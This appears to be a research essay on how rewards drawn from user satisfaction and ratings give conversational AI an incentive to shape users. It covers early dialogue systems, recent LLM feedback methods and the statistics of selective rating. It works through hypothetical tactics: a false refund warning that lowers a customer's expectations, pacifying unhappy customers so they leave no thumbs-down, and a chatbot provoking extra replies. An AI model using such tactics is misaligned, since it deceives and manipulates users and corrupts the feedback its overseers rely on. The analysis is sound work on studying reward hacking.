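Putting the refund customer in a better mood can raise the reward in two ways. If she is the rater, she may give the same transcript a higher score. If someone else rates the transcript, her mood can still raise the score by changing what she types.

### Fix the transcript, change the rater

Let x be the full text of a conversation, including the user's messages, and let θ be the rater's state of mind when they give the score. A *transcript reward* g(x) depends only on the text, so it is the same whoever reads the conversation. A *rater-state reward* f(x, θ) also depends on the rater's state of mind, so at least some transcripts would get different scores in different states. The DR-MDP of Carroll and colleagues allows for this, because R_θ and R_θ′ can differ for the same event.

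A reward depends on the rater's state of mind if changing that state can change the reward while the transcript stays the same. Suppose two customers have word-for-word the same refund chat, but the first had read that the shop never pays refunds and the second expected her money the same day. If only the first customer presses thumbs-up, the reward from the button depends on the rater's state of mind. A program that awards a point whenever the transcript contains an order number and a refund date gives both chats the same score, because its reward depends only on the transcript.

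With a transcript reward, the customer is only part of the environment. Her messages help determine the transcript, but she can't affect the score in any other way. With a rater-state reward, she is also the judge, and the assistant's messages may have changed her state of mind by the time she gives a score.

This question is hard to test on people because nobody can have the same conversation twice with a fresh mind. The travel-bot experiment by Khadpe and colleagues came close. People with different expectations had similar chats but gave different ratings.

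*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, gives a smaller example. Weeks after a chat, one participant tried to reproduce the ratings they had given it, and matched their earlier rating for clarity but not for fit. This is one person and one conversation, and the mismatch may reflect poor memory more than a changed opinion.

### Six sources of reward

Even if a reward depends on the rater's state of mind, the assistant may be unable to exploit this. A tired annotator may give a lower score, but the assistant's conversation with the customer did not make the annotator tired. The table therefore also shows whether the assistant can change the rater's state of mind by talking to the user.

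| Who or what gives the reward | Can one transcript get different scores? | Can the assistant change the scorer by talking to the user? |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that reads the transcript | Only through random variation | No |
| A reward model trained on outside raters | No | No |
| An outside annotator | Yes, since annotators differ | No, only through what the annotator reads |
| A reward model trained on participants' ratings | No | No, but its scores include the usual effect of shaping |
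| A simulated user with a hidden state | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |
| The live user | Yes | Yes |

A reward model trained on participants' own ratings gives a transcript reward, because it takes in only text, but its score estimates the average rating that users gave after similar conversations. In the worked example, a well-fitted reward model would score the shaping opening 0.85 and the plain one 0.75, because its training ratings reflect the customers' improved mood.

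Training on these scores pushes the assistant in the same direction as training on the ratings themselves. In the gradient formula, the rating R multiplies a bracket, B(x), that depends only on the text. Let r(x) be the average rating for transcript x. Then

average of R × B(x) = average of r(x) × B(x)

The equality is exact only if the reward model is right about every transcript. When the equality holds, the false warning gets its extra 0.10 even when it did not affect the customer's mood, because the model rewards text that usually does.

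*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model of this kind. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold a reply and choose a "Love" reaction. The researchers trained a classifier to predict this reaction from the reply, the user's latest prompt and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. They used it alongside one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Because its input includes the earlier turns, the classifier can learn that replies earn more Love reactions after some kinds of conversation than after others.

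A reward model also preserves the opinions its raters held when they gave their ratings. Carroll and colleagues call the idealised version of this *initial reward*, in which everything that follows is scored according to the person's starting state. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot can't raise its score by changing his preferences, but it may go on encouraging those patterns after he would have begun to question them.

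### What a simulated user's hidden state contains

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated users to evaluate the assistant privately before writing each message. The evaluation includes a first-person thought and a rating of the last reply from 1 to 5. Although it resembles a state of mind, the simulator generates it from the conversation so far and a description of the user's goal. For a given goal, the rating is therefore a reward that depends only on the transcript and chance.

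The researchers had no record of what real users thought, so they had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer each user's evaluation from the text of real ChatGPT conversations, including the user's next message. The simulated user's private rating therefore imitates an outside judge's guess. A designer could instead give each simulated user a hidden mood that starts at a random level and changes with every message. The assistant could then raise the rating by improving that mood, as it could with a live user.

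Naous and colleagues also compared two rewards for training a small assistant, the simulated user's own ratings and scores from a separate language model. Before training, the assistant's answers met 28.8 percent of the checklist requirements for a set of tasks from real users. Training on the simulated user's ratings raised this to 41.4 percent, and training on the separate model's scores raised it to 41.1 percent. The difference between the two is smaller than the variation between repeated measurements.

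The simulated user's ratings, however, required less than half the computation, which gives developers a practical reason to use one program as both environment and evaluator. The checklists measured whether answers met a task's requirements, so they could not show whether the assistant had also learned to please the simulated user in other ways.

### How a transcript reward can still favour shaping

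Suppose a language model scores the refund chat after it ends, giving 0.2 + 0.5q, plus 0.3 if the customer's last message is something like "thanks, that's perfect". If a customer with disposition m writes such a message with probability m, the average score is 0.2 + 0.5q + 0.3m, the same formula as for the customer's own rating. The false warning still raises the average score from 0.75 to 0.85, although the customer no longer rates anything.

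This reward passes the test because changing the customer's mood doesn't change the score of a finished transcript. But her mood affects which transcript the conversation produces, so the assistant still has an incentive to change her mood. In the earlier comparison, the outside rater preferred the plain opening because the example assumed that the customer's gratitude would not sway the rater.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested what happens when a chatbot chooses its messages based on the reactions they are likely to get. They used 3.1 million messages that people had written to BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta. For each of several signals, such as whether the user replied at all or replied joyfully, they trained a classifier to predict the signal from the conversation so far and the chatbot's next message.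 The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate messages and sent the one the classifier scored highest.

Crowdworkers compared the new messages with the ordinary chatbot's. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the new message won minus the percentage it lost. A language model labelled the unwanted behaviour, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90 percent of the time.

| Signal used to choose messages | Lead over the ordinary chatbot (points) | Controversial messages | Unfriendly messages |
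|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The reply has at least 20 words | 12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The reply is positive and has at least 5 words | 6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| The reply is joyful and has at least 5 words | 9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting messages that were likely to get any reply produced the most controversial messages, and crowdworkers did not prefer them. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking users into answering once more. Selecting for several of the signals also made it ask more questions, including off-topic ones. Selecting for joyful replies halved the share of controversial messages, but they warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as social injustice.

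The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, and each signal covered only the next message. The researchers also tried to predict how long the rest of the conversation would be, but could not train an effective classifier. The study is therefore good evidence about which messages such a reward favours, but weaker evidence about what a chatbot would learn to do over a whole conversation.

### Rewards from the user's next message

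Several methods from 2025 and 2026 turn the user's next message into a training signal, so developers can learn from ordinary conversations without asking for ratings. The simplest method uses a list of keywords. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) raises the reward by up to 1 for words such as "thanks" or "continue" and lowers it by 1 for words such as "incorrect" or "redo". The reward changes only which of the user's stored preferences the system retrieves, not the language model, so the system has little room to learn new ways of influencing people.

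*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used users' next messages to train a general reward model. A language model sorted messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, by how satisfied the user seemed with the previous reply. The researchers discarded unclear cases and scored the rest from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction. The reward model predicts this score from a conversation and a reply, and can be used to train other models.

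The researchers counted a relevant follow-up question as positive engagement, which scores 3, so the reward favours replies that keep users asking questions. This is similar to the BlenderBot signal for getting any reply, except that the question must be on the same topic. They also marked an unclear message as positive if it was close to a satisfied one on a similar subject, so a user's thanks can earn credit for a neighbouring reply as well as the one it answers.

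Users' reactions can also be a poor guide to what a model should do. Peng and colleagues noticed that people often respond angrily when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. They had a language model find and correct 572 such cases among about 186,000 examples. The smaller version of their reward model scored 90.4 percent with these corrections and 28.5 percent without them on a test of whether it scores refusals of sensitive requests higher. Without the corrections, the reward would have taught a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse.

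Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used complaints more directly. When a user's next message asked for something different, a model rewrote the previous reply accordingly. Training then taught the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. The researchers also summarised each user's preferences from past conversations and used the summary in training and when generating replies.

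Another method uses no scores. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) measured how the probability of each word in a model's reply changed when the user's next message was added to the model's input. In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, receives a sentence and complains. Adding the complaint lowers the probability of the extra words, so training makes the model less likely to produce them.

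Under idealised assumptions, the change in the log-probability of a whole reply can be proved to equal the interacting user's hidden reward for it, apart from a normalising term. The user then evaluates the reply without being asked, and a misled user who is pleased with it would send training in the wrong direction.

In WildChat conversations, users complain far more often than they give thanks. Jin and colleagues classified 26.5 percent of user messages as renewed attempts with feedback and 1.25 percent as praise. Peng and colleagues looked only at follow-up messages and found that about 17 percent were negative and 1 percent positive. A model trained on rewards of this kind therefore mostly learns which replies draw complaints.

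A model can avoid a complaint by giving a better answer or by convincing the user that there is nothing to complain about. The false refund warning could convince the user in this way, because a customer who expects to wait a month is unlikely to object to five days. However, most of these methods use a user's message to score only the reply just before it, so they would not reward an opening message for preventing a complaint several turns later.

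### Do participants and outside raters agree?

If the transcript contained everything that affects the rating, careful outside readers should give roughly the same scores as the people who had the conversation. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot. After each conversation, participants reviewed it and recorded how they had felt at each turn. Outside readers and a language model then judged the same conversations.

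Meshi and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two raters put everything in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For satisfaction, τ between outside people and participants was about 0.155. Ignoring ties, this means they ordered a pair of cases the same way about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. τ between the language model and participants was similar, at 0.165. The outside people and the language model agreed with each other much more closely, with a τ of 0.579, or about 79 percent of pairs.

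The outside judges agreed with each other too well to have been careless. They seem to have found the same signs of satisfaction in the text, while the participants' ratings depended largely on something else. Part of the difference may have nothing to do with mood. A shopper knows whether she likes the shoes, which the transcript may not show, and her ratings may also vary at random.

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between users' ratings and outsiders' ratings. People rated their own chats, and three outsiders then rated some of the same chats as if they had been the user. The users' and outsiders' ratings of how much the user liked the chat had a correlation of 0.35 in conversations about factual topics and only 0.14 in conversations about emotional experiences. Each figure comes from about 50 conversations,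 and the outsiders agreed poorly with one another, which alone would keep the correlations low.

The gap between outside raters and users is much smaller for single replies. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) reports a correlation of 0.76 between outside ratings of one response and the users' own. When the raters judged the interaction so far, the correlation fell to 0.32. Agreement among the outside raters also fell, from 0.94 to 0.20, so part of the drop is due to the raters finding the task hard. But the result fits the argument about longer horizons, since a user's feelings about a whole interaction have had more time to move away from what a reader can see.

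People are also poor at reading strangers' feelings outside conversations. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers said they had expressed in their posts with those that other people and language models detected. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the results ranged from 0 to 0.45.

These studies show that the reward changes when outside readers replace participants as raters. They do not show that the chatbot caused the difference, because a participant's rating also reflects her mood before the conversation and facts only she knows. To isolate the chatbot's effect, a study would need to vary how the chatbot influences the user's state of mind while keeping the rest of the conversation as similar as possible.

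Agreement is much higher for averages over many conversations. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine models on a maths problem or a document and then rated the interaction. Among pairs of people who wrote about the same topic with the same model, 78.5 percent gave different ratings, though their conversations also differed.

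The researchers then had GPT-4o rate the same conversations and averaged the scores within 27 groups, such as one model on problems of one difficulty. GPT-4o's averages correlated with the participants' averages at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents. Averaging largely cancels out individual moods and tastes, so the transcripts were enough to tell which models people liked better.

These high correlations don't establish that outside judges can safely replace participants. Training follows average rewards, but averaging removes only differences between users that are unrelated to the model. If a model reliably puts its users in a generous mood, all of their ratings rise together and the effect remains in the average. None of the nine models had been trained on these participants' ratings, so the correlations provide little evidence about how well outside judges would agree with users whom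 a model had learned to influence.

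## What happened when dialogue researchers made user satisfaction the reward?

Callers to TOOT, AT&T's train timetable system, supplied its reward directly by saying whether they would use it again. Researchers at the same laboratory also rewarded the system indirectly, for the features of a call they had found to satisfy people.

### A formula for satisfaction

In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed a way to compare dialogue systems that do the same job differently. They assumed that the overall goal of such a system is to satisfy its users, and that satisfaction depends on whether the task succeeds and how much time and trouble the dialogue takes.

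To measure success, the researchers list the facts that the caller and the system have to exchange. For a train enquiry these are the two cities, the part of the day and the departure time. They then compare the facts exchanged in each call with a key for the task they gave the caller. The score is the kappa statistic:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of facts that match the key, and P(E) is the proportion that would match by chance. A κ of 1 means everything matched, and 0 means the system did no better than chance. In the researchers' hypothetical example, one system checks each city with a separate question and another works the check into its next question. P(E) is 7.9 percent. The first system gets 79.5 percent of the facts right, for a κ of 0.78, and the second gets 59 percent right, for a κ of 0.56.

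The costs, c₁, c₂ and so on, can include the number of utterances and the number of *repairs*, which are utterances spent on clearing up a misunderstanding. The full formula is

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

where N restates each measure as a number of standard deviations above or below its average, so that the measures are on one scale. The weights α and wᵢ come from the callers. Each caller fills in a satisfaction survey, and a linear regression finds the weights that best predict the answers.

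With 16 invented callers, the regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. The second system scores 0.44 and the first −0.44, although the first has the higher κ among these callers (0.83 against 0.66). The difference falls just short of statistical significance. "Performance" here means predicted satisfaction, so a less successful system can score higher if callers dislike repairs enough.

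Once the researchers have the weights, they can compute the score from records of the call instead of surveying callers. The reward then depends, more or less, on the transcript rather than on the caller's state of mind.

### ELVIS and the belief that the task was done

Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used this method to train ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone. ELVIS could open by telling callers what to say, or greet them and let them decide what to do next. It also had three ways of summarising a mailbox and three ways of responding when several messages matched a request. During training it chose among these options at random. Each of 73 people made three calls to complete set tasks, such as finding out where and when a meeting was, which gave 219 dialogues.

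After each call, callers answered nine survey questions, and Walker added up the answers to get a satisfaction score between 8 and 40. One question was "Did ELVIS work the way you expected him to in this conversation?", so the expectations a caller formed during the call could affect the score.

The regression on these surveys gave the following function, again with each measure in standard deviations:

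Performance = 0.27 × Comp + 0.54 × MRS − 0.09 × BargeIn% + 0.15 × Rejection%

*Comp* is whether the caller thought she had completed the task, and *MRS* is a score for how well the system recognised her speech. *BargeIn%* measures how often she interrupted, and *Rejection%* measures how often the system replied that it had not understood. Rejections raise predicted satisfaction, which seems odd, but this weight may be a correction because the recognition score already takes them into account. The function explained 39 percent of the variation in satisfaction, and 38 percent in calls that Walker held back from the fitting, so most of the variation remained unexplained.

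The first term matters most for the argument about shaping. Walker could have measured success objectively, because callers also wrote down the information they had obtained, and she could have checked it against a key. She instead used the callers' own belief that they had finished, because it had predicted satisfaction better in earlier results. This was the right choice for predicting satisfaction, but it meant that callers who wrongly believed they had finished raised the reward as much as those who were right.

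According to the published figures, callers thought they had completed the task in 85 percent of the training calls, so one standard deviation of Comp is about 0.36. Changing a caller's answer from no to yes raises Comp by about 2.8 standard deviations and adds about 0.76 to the reward. Speech recognition would have to improve by 1.4 standard deviations to add as much.

ELVIS received zero reward until the end of the call, when it received the value of this function. Walker trained the system with Q-learning, which credited this final value to the opening that ELVIS chose near the start and kept to throughout the call.

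Walker reduced the description of a call to 18 states so that ELVIS could learn from 219 dialogues. The states recorded whether ELVIS knew the caller's name, which opening it had used, how far the tasks had progressed and whether the caller wanted to read or summarise messages. This still left 1,062,882 possible policies.

Training selected a policy that opened by telling callers what to say and read out the first matching message without waiting for them to choose one. Walker tested this policy, with one style of summary throughout, on six new people who made 18 calls.

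| Average per call | Training (random choices) | Test (learned policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 40 | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| Caller thought the task was complete | 85% | 94% |
| Recognition score | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Length in seconds | 312 | 369 |
| Interruptions by the caller | 3.7 | 7.8 |

Satisfaction rose by 4.2 points, which was barely significant (p = 0.047), although the calls were longer and callers interrupted more than twice as often. The interruptions lowered ELVIS's reward only slightly because they had a small weight in it. Some of the gain came from dropping the worse opening, which averaged 25.0 in the training calls, compared with 28.9 for the directive opening.

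With six test users, the result is weak evidence about how much such training helps. The comparison also covers only whether callers thought they had gotten the right information, so it is unclear whether more of them actually did. Those who thought so were probably right in most cases, since someone who has to write down a meeting time will notice if she doesn't have one.

Walker explained that she didn't simply reward task completion because people could complete the tasks with any version of ELVIS, so that reward would have shown no difference between the strategies. She also noted that her callers were novices whose preferences might change with experience, which would change the reward function too. In DR-MDP terms, θ might change over repeated use, though she didn't discuss whether the system might change it deliberately.

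### NJFun and a reward from the log

The next AT&T system, NJFun, used a different reward. Singh, Litman and colleagues trained it as a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey (*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, 2000). NJFun had to find out what the caller wanted to do, in which town and at what time of day, then search a database. It learned when to ask open or restrictive questions, and when to check that it had heard correctly.

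At the end of each call, NJFun asked for a verdict of "good", "so-so" or "bad", and callers then filled in a survey. Singh and colleagues could have used any of these answers as the reward. A companion paper, *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System* (Singh, Kearns and colleagues, 2000), lists satisfaction, task completion and sales figures as natural choices. The researchers chose completion and measured it from the system's log, without using the caller's opinion. A call earned +1 if NJFun had searched for exactly the activity, town and time in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise.

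A training group of 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls, and a separate group of 21 made 124 calls to the system trained on them. Completion rose from 52 to 64 percent, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). A version of the completion measure that gave credit for partly correct searches improved significantly.

None of the callers' own ratings changed significantly. The rating at the end of the call, scored from −1 to 1, went from 0.18 to 0.11, and willingness to use the system again went from 2.87 to 2.72 out of 5. Singh and colleagues also noticed fewer very high and very low ratings, which they could not explain.

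ELVIS learned from a reward based on a model of user satisfaction, and satisfaction rose. Task completion rose in NJFun, whose reward was computed from the call log, but satisfaction did not. The systems were different and had few callers, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect if satisfaction and task success are partly separate targets.

NJFun's callers changed during the experiment. Each person had six tasks, and the learned policy raised completion from 46 to 69 percent on the last four. On the first two, completion fell from 66 to 55 percent, though this difference was not significant. Singh and colleagues suspected that the training had favoured people who already knew how to talk to the system. The users were part of the environment and changed with experience, but they did not supply the reward, so changing how they judged NJFun would not have increased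 its reward.

### Learning directly from callers' ratings

NJFun could use an objective reward because the researchers had assigned the tasks. With real callers, the goal is usually unknown, so a system cannot check whether it was met. A group at the University of Cambridge therefore asked callers whether they had got what they wanted. Its test system gave restaurant information over the telephone and learned while in use, updating after each call.

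Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) describe a problem with this approach in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*. In one of their examples, the researchers tell a caller to get a restaurant's telephone number and address. She asks only for the number, thanks the system and rates the call a success, but it fails by the objective measure because she never asked for the address.

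In earlier work, the group had discarded every call in which the caller's rating and the objective measure disagreed. They needed about 700 calls to get 500 usable ones, and they still had to know each caller's task.

Su and colleagues instead trained a reward model alongside the dialogue policy. After each call, the model estimated the probability that the caller would answer yes to the question "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" If the estimate was between 15 and 85 percent, the system asked the caller. Otherwise it used the model's prediction. A successful call earned 20 points, and each turn subtracted one. The model also allowed for noise in the ratings, so one odd rating did not change its estimates much.

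The researchers used paid callers to compare four sources for the success bonus. The table shows the percentage of callers who said they had found everything, during two stages of training.

| Source of the success bonus | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's rating, if it matched the objective measure | 85.0 | – |
| Model trained on simulated calls | 89.0 | – |
| Caller's rating, always | 90.7 | 87.1 |
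| Reward model, asking the caller when unsure | 91.7 | 90.9 |

In the earlier stage, the last three were too close to separate. In the later stage, the selective method did significantly better than using every rating, and it needed only about 150 ratings in each run of 850 calls. But when it relied on its own prediction, it recognised only about half of the calls that callers considered failures, so the system received the success bonus for roughly 100 calls that had disappointed the caller.

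Su and colleagues attributed errors in callers' ratings to carelessness and forgetfulness, and modelled them as random noise. This works for a caller who presses the wrong key, but it would not help if the system's own behaviour caused the error, for example if a confident closing message led many callers to forget the address. The evaluation could not reveal such an error either, because it also relied on what callers said.

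### Estimating satisfaction turn by turn

Other researchers asked outsiders to judge satisfaction. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes two ways to score each exchange. Callers can press a number from 1 to 5 after every turn, or experts can score each exchange from a recording of the dialogue. Alexander Schmitt and Stefan Ultes developed the expert version and called it *interaction quality*.

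Expert raters are outside the conversation, so the system can influence them only through the record of it. According to Su and colleagues, Ultes and Wolfgang Minker found in 2015 that expert ratings of satisfaction correlated strongly with task success. In 2017, Ultes and several of the Cambridge researchers used estimated satisfaction as a reward for training dialogue systems. But human scores for every turn are expensive.

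Liang, Takanobu and colleagues (2021), in *Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service*, estimated satisfaction at each turn without turn-level ratings. They had 1,294 chats between customers and an online shopping assistant, many of them about refunds, with one rating per chat. Their model assigns a positive or negative change in satisfaction to each turn and adds up the changes to estimate satisfaction with the whole chat. To train it, they repeatedly paired a chat that had satisfied the customer with one that had not, and rewarded the model when it gave the satisfying chat the higher total. The trained model ranked a satisfying chat above a dissatisfying one about 86 percent of the time.

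The estimator was meant to identify unhappy customers during a chat so that the shop could transfer them to a human agent. A customer's mood can affect the score without harming this use, since the shop wants to know who is annoyed. Liang and colleagues also planned to use the estimates to retrain the assistant. Like other transcript rewards, the estimates could then favour messages that only made customers sound happier.

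The satisfaction estimates depended more on the type of request than on the text of the conversation. Removing the text lowered the ranking accuracy from 86 to 83 percent, while removing the type of request lowered it to 78 percent. This suggests that the customer's problem strongly affected her satisfaction whatever the assistant wrote, which would limit what an assistant could gain by influencing her.

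### Why these systems had little room to shape anyone

None of these studies reports a system that learned to manipulate its callers, but that is weak evidence that the incentive is harmless, because the systems had little ability to manipulate anyone. NJFun could choose between two actions in 42 situations, which allows about 4.4 trillion policies, but all of them use the same 13 hand-written prompts for asking and checking. NJFun could not, for example, falsely warn a caller that wineries are usually fully booked. The designers also made sure that every possible sequence of prompts would seem sensible to a caller.

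The calls were also short and practical. NJFun's callers spoke between 3 and 11 times in each training call, and the Cambridge system's successful calls averaged fewer than ten turns. A system giving out a winery's opening hours has little chance to change the caller's mood or beliefs, and she can judge the call by whether she got the hours.

ELVIS came closest to shaping its callers, in a harmless way. Its preferred opening told callers what they could say, and one survey question was whether they had known what they could say. The opening therefore plausibly raised their ratings, and so the reward, by changing what they knew. This was possible because the designers had written such a prompt.

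A language model writes its own prompts to the user. These can include any warning, compliment or promise that a person might type, so the designers can no longer check each option in advance. The model can also discuss subjects on which the user cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one, and it can make small talk, which none of the telephone systems did.

Small talk does seem to matter to people. *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* (Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, 2011) applied the PARADISE method to conversations between library users and human librarians. Task success and dialogue costs alone did not predict satisfaction well. How often the two people talked over each other when they were not discussing books predicted it somewhat better. The researchers took this overlapping speech as a sign of rapport.

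The number of vague requests also helped predict satisfaction, which the researchers took as a sign of how often the librarian had found a specific book for someone who wasn't sure what they wanted. In the terms of the refund example, the first finding reflects the user's disposition (m) and the second reflects the quality of the help (q). The study found only correlations, so the satisfied users may have been chattier to begin with. But a chatbot, unlike a telephone system with fixed prompts, can build rapport with its users.

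The other change is that users often cannot check the answer. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, for example, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) asked programmers to use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to decide whether a medical records program met requirements from a US health privacy law. For each requirement, Copilot had to judge how well the program satisfied it, explain why and point to the relevant code. Two experts had already worked out the answers.

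The programmers agreed with the assistant 91 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the part of the answer. Its judgments and code locations had F1 scores of 0.38 and 0.20 when measured against the experts, where 1 is perfect. Its explanations scored 0.52 on a measure of similarity in meaning, which is not directly comparable to F1. The code locations, the least accurate part, received the highest average approval, although the three averages were close.

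In one case, the requirement concerned procedures for creating passwords, but the assistant cited the code for resetting them. The participant strongly agreed. A caller to ELVIS would have noticed a missing meeting time, but catching this mistake takes careful reading.

The researchers then fitted a PARADISE formula to 32 of the conversations, starting with 21 candidate features and eliminating all but three. Longer responses lowered satisfaction (a weight of −0.58), as did more turns in which the assistant supplied information (−0.49), while turns in which it took the initiative raised it (+0.42). Task success was the last feature they removed, and a larger study might have kept it. With so many candidate features for 32 conversations, the exact formula may not hold up with other users.

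They advised developers, "Do not optimize an agent against this function." They expected that doing so would make wrong answers more convincing without making the assistant more accurate, but they did not test this by training an assistant on the formula. The closest test is the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on imperfect approval raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

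## What changes when users choose whether to rate?

The people who tested the telephone systems had agreed to give a verdict after each call, but the refund customer can press thumbs-up, press thumbs-down or close the window without rating, as most users do. If satisfied and dissatisfied customers are not equally likely to press a button, an assistant can raise its reward by influencing which customers rate, even when every rating is honest.

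### How many people rate, and who they are

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) counted how often Google developers rated an internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, a random sample of 372 regular users rated about 200 of 36,000 turns and about 120 of about 6,300 conversations.

Users of the Meta AI chatbot gave a Love reaction to about one message in a thousand. BlenderBot users rated messages far more often, giving a thumbs-up to 2.6 percent and a thumbs-down to 2.2 percent, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). In a challenge for spoken chatbots described in *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020), users could score whole conversations, but more than half ended without a score.

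| Product | Kind of rating | Messages rated | Conversations rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Love reaction | 0.1% | – |
| Google's internal coding assistant | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% | 2% |
| BlenderBot | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 4.8% | 19% |
| Spoken chatbots in the challenge | One score per conversation | – | Under 50% |

Researchers also often say that 1 to 3 percent of chatbot users give ratings. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure secondhand, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) repeats it. It is a share of users, not messages, so it isn't comparable with most of the table. The equivalent figure for BlenderBot was 31 percent. A product can collect more ratings by asking more often, but Chang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that frequent requests make users less satisfied.

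People who rate differ from those who don't. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, mostly young and male. Daily users were more likely to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The most common reason among the 78 who had never given feedback through the interface was not knowing they could. They recruited partly through forums for keen users and were looking for people who had given feedback, so the survey doesn't show what share of users rate. It also relied on respondents' memory.

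Ratings also depend on the topic and the point in the conversation. Meta's researchers found that Love reactions clustered in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and that people often used them to end a conversation. According to Wang and colleagues, people who rate chatbots often hold extreme opinions, positive or negative.

### Ratings that are missing for a reason

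Suppose the shop's customers seldom rate chats held late at night, whether or not they got what they wanted. The shop can correct for this by averaging the ratings for night and day chats separately, then weighting each average by its share of all chats, including unrated ones. The correction works because, among the night chats, whether a customer leaves a rating doesn't depend on what that rating would be.

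Ratings are *missing not at random* when whether a user gives one depends on what it would be. For example, if dissatisfied customers are three times as likely to rate a chat as satisfied customers with the same problem at the same hour, grouping the chats by hour or by problem doesn't remove the difference. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) treats chatbot ratings as missing not at random, with dissatisfied users over-represented.

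The BlenderBot data allow a rough estimate of how often users rate messages that satisfy them and messages that don't. About 54 percent of the rated messages got a thumbs-up, but crowdworkers judged 82.5 percent of a sample of about 6,200 unrated messages to be good. If "good" means that the message satisfied the user, and if the users' ratings were accurate, users rated about 3 percent of the messages that satisfied them and 12 percent of those that did not. The estimate depends on the crowdworkers' judgments, and outside readers often disagree with users about how satisfying a conversation was.

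The shop cannot get such an estimate from the ratings alone. Let s be the share of customers who are satisfied, p_s the chance that a satisfied customer rates, and p_d the chance that a dissatisfied one does. The shop sees only the rate of thumbs-ups, s × p_s, and the rate of thumbs-downs, (1 − s) × p_d. Two rates cannot determine three unknowns, which Morandi and Viswanathan identify as the central difficulty.

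Suppose the shop gets 14 thumbs-ups and 18 thumbs-downs in every 1,000 chats. This would happen if 70 percent of customers were satisfied and dissatisfied ones were three times as likely to rate. It would also happen if about 44 percent were satisfied and everyone was equally likely to rate.

### How an assistant can gain from silence

If a thumbs-up counts as +1, a thumbs-down as −1 and silence as 0, the average reward per chat is

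s × p_s − (1 − s) × p_d

Suppose s = 0.7, p_s = 0.02 and p_d = 0.06. Out of 1,000 customers, 700 are satisfied and 14 of them press thumbs-up, while 300 are dissatisfied and 18 of them press thumbs-down. The average reward is −0.004, although most customers are satisfied.

The assistant can now raise its reward in three ways. It can get more satisfied customers to rate, for instance by adding "if this helped, please press thumbs-up" whenever a customer thanks it. Suppose this doubles p_s to 0.04. It can soothe dissatisfied customers so that they leave without rating, perhaps by telling them a manager will look into the complaint, and so reduce p_d to 0.02. Or it can solve more problems and raise s to 0.8.

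| Change | Satisfied | Thumbs-ups per 1,000 | Thumbs-downs per 1,000 | Average, silence counted as 0 | Average over rated chats only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 14 | 18 | −0.004 | −0.13 |
| Satisfied customers rate more | 70% | 28 | 18 | +0.010 | +0.22 |
| Dissatisfied customers rate less | 70% | 14 | 6 | +0.008 | +0.40 |
| More customers are satisfied | 80% | 16 | 12 | +0.004 | +0.14 |

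Solving more problems is the only change that helps anyone, but it earns the least reward. The assistant would have to satisfy 87.5 percent of customers to earn as much as it would by asking for thumbs-ups.

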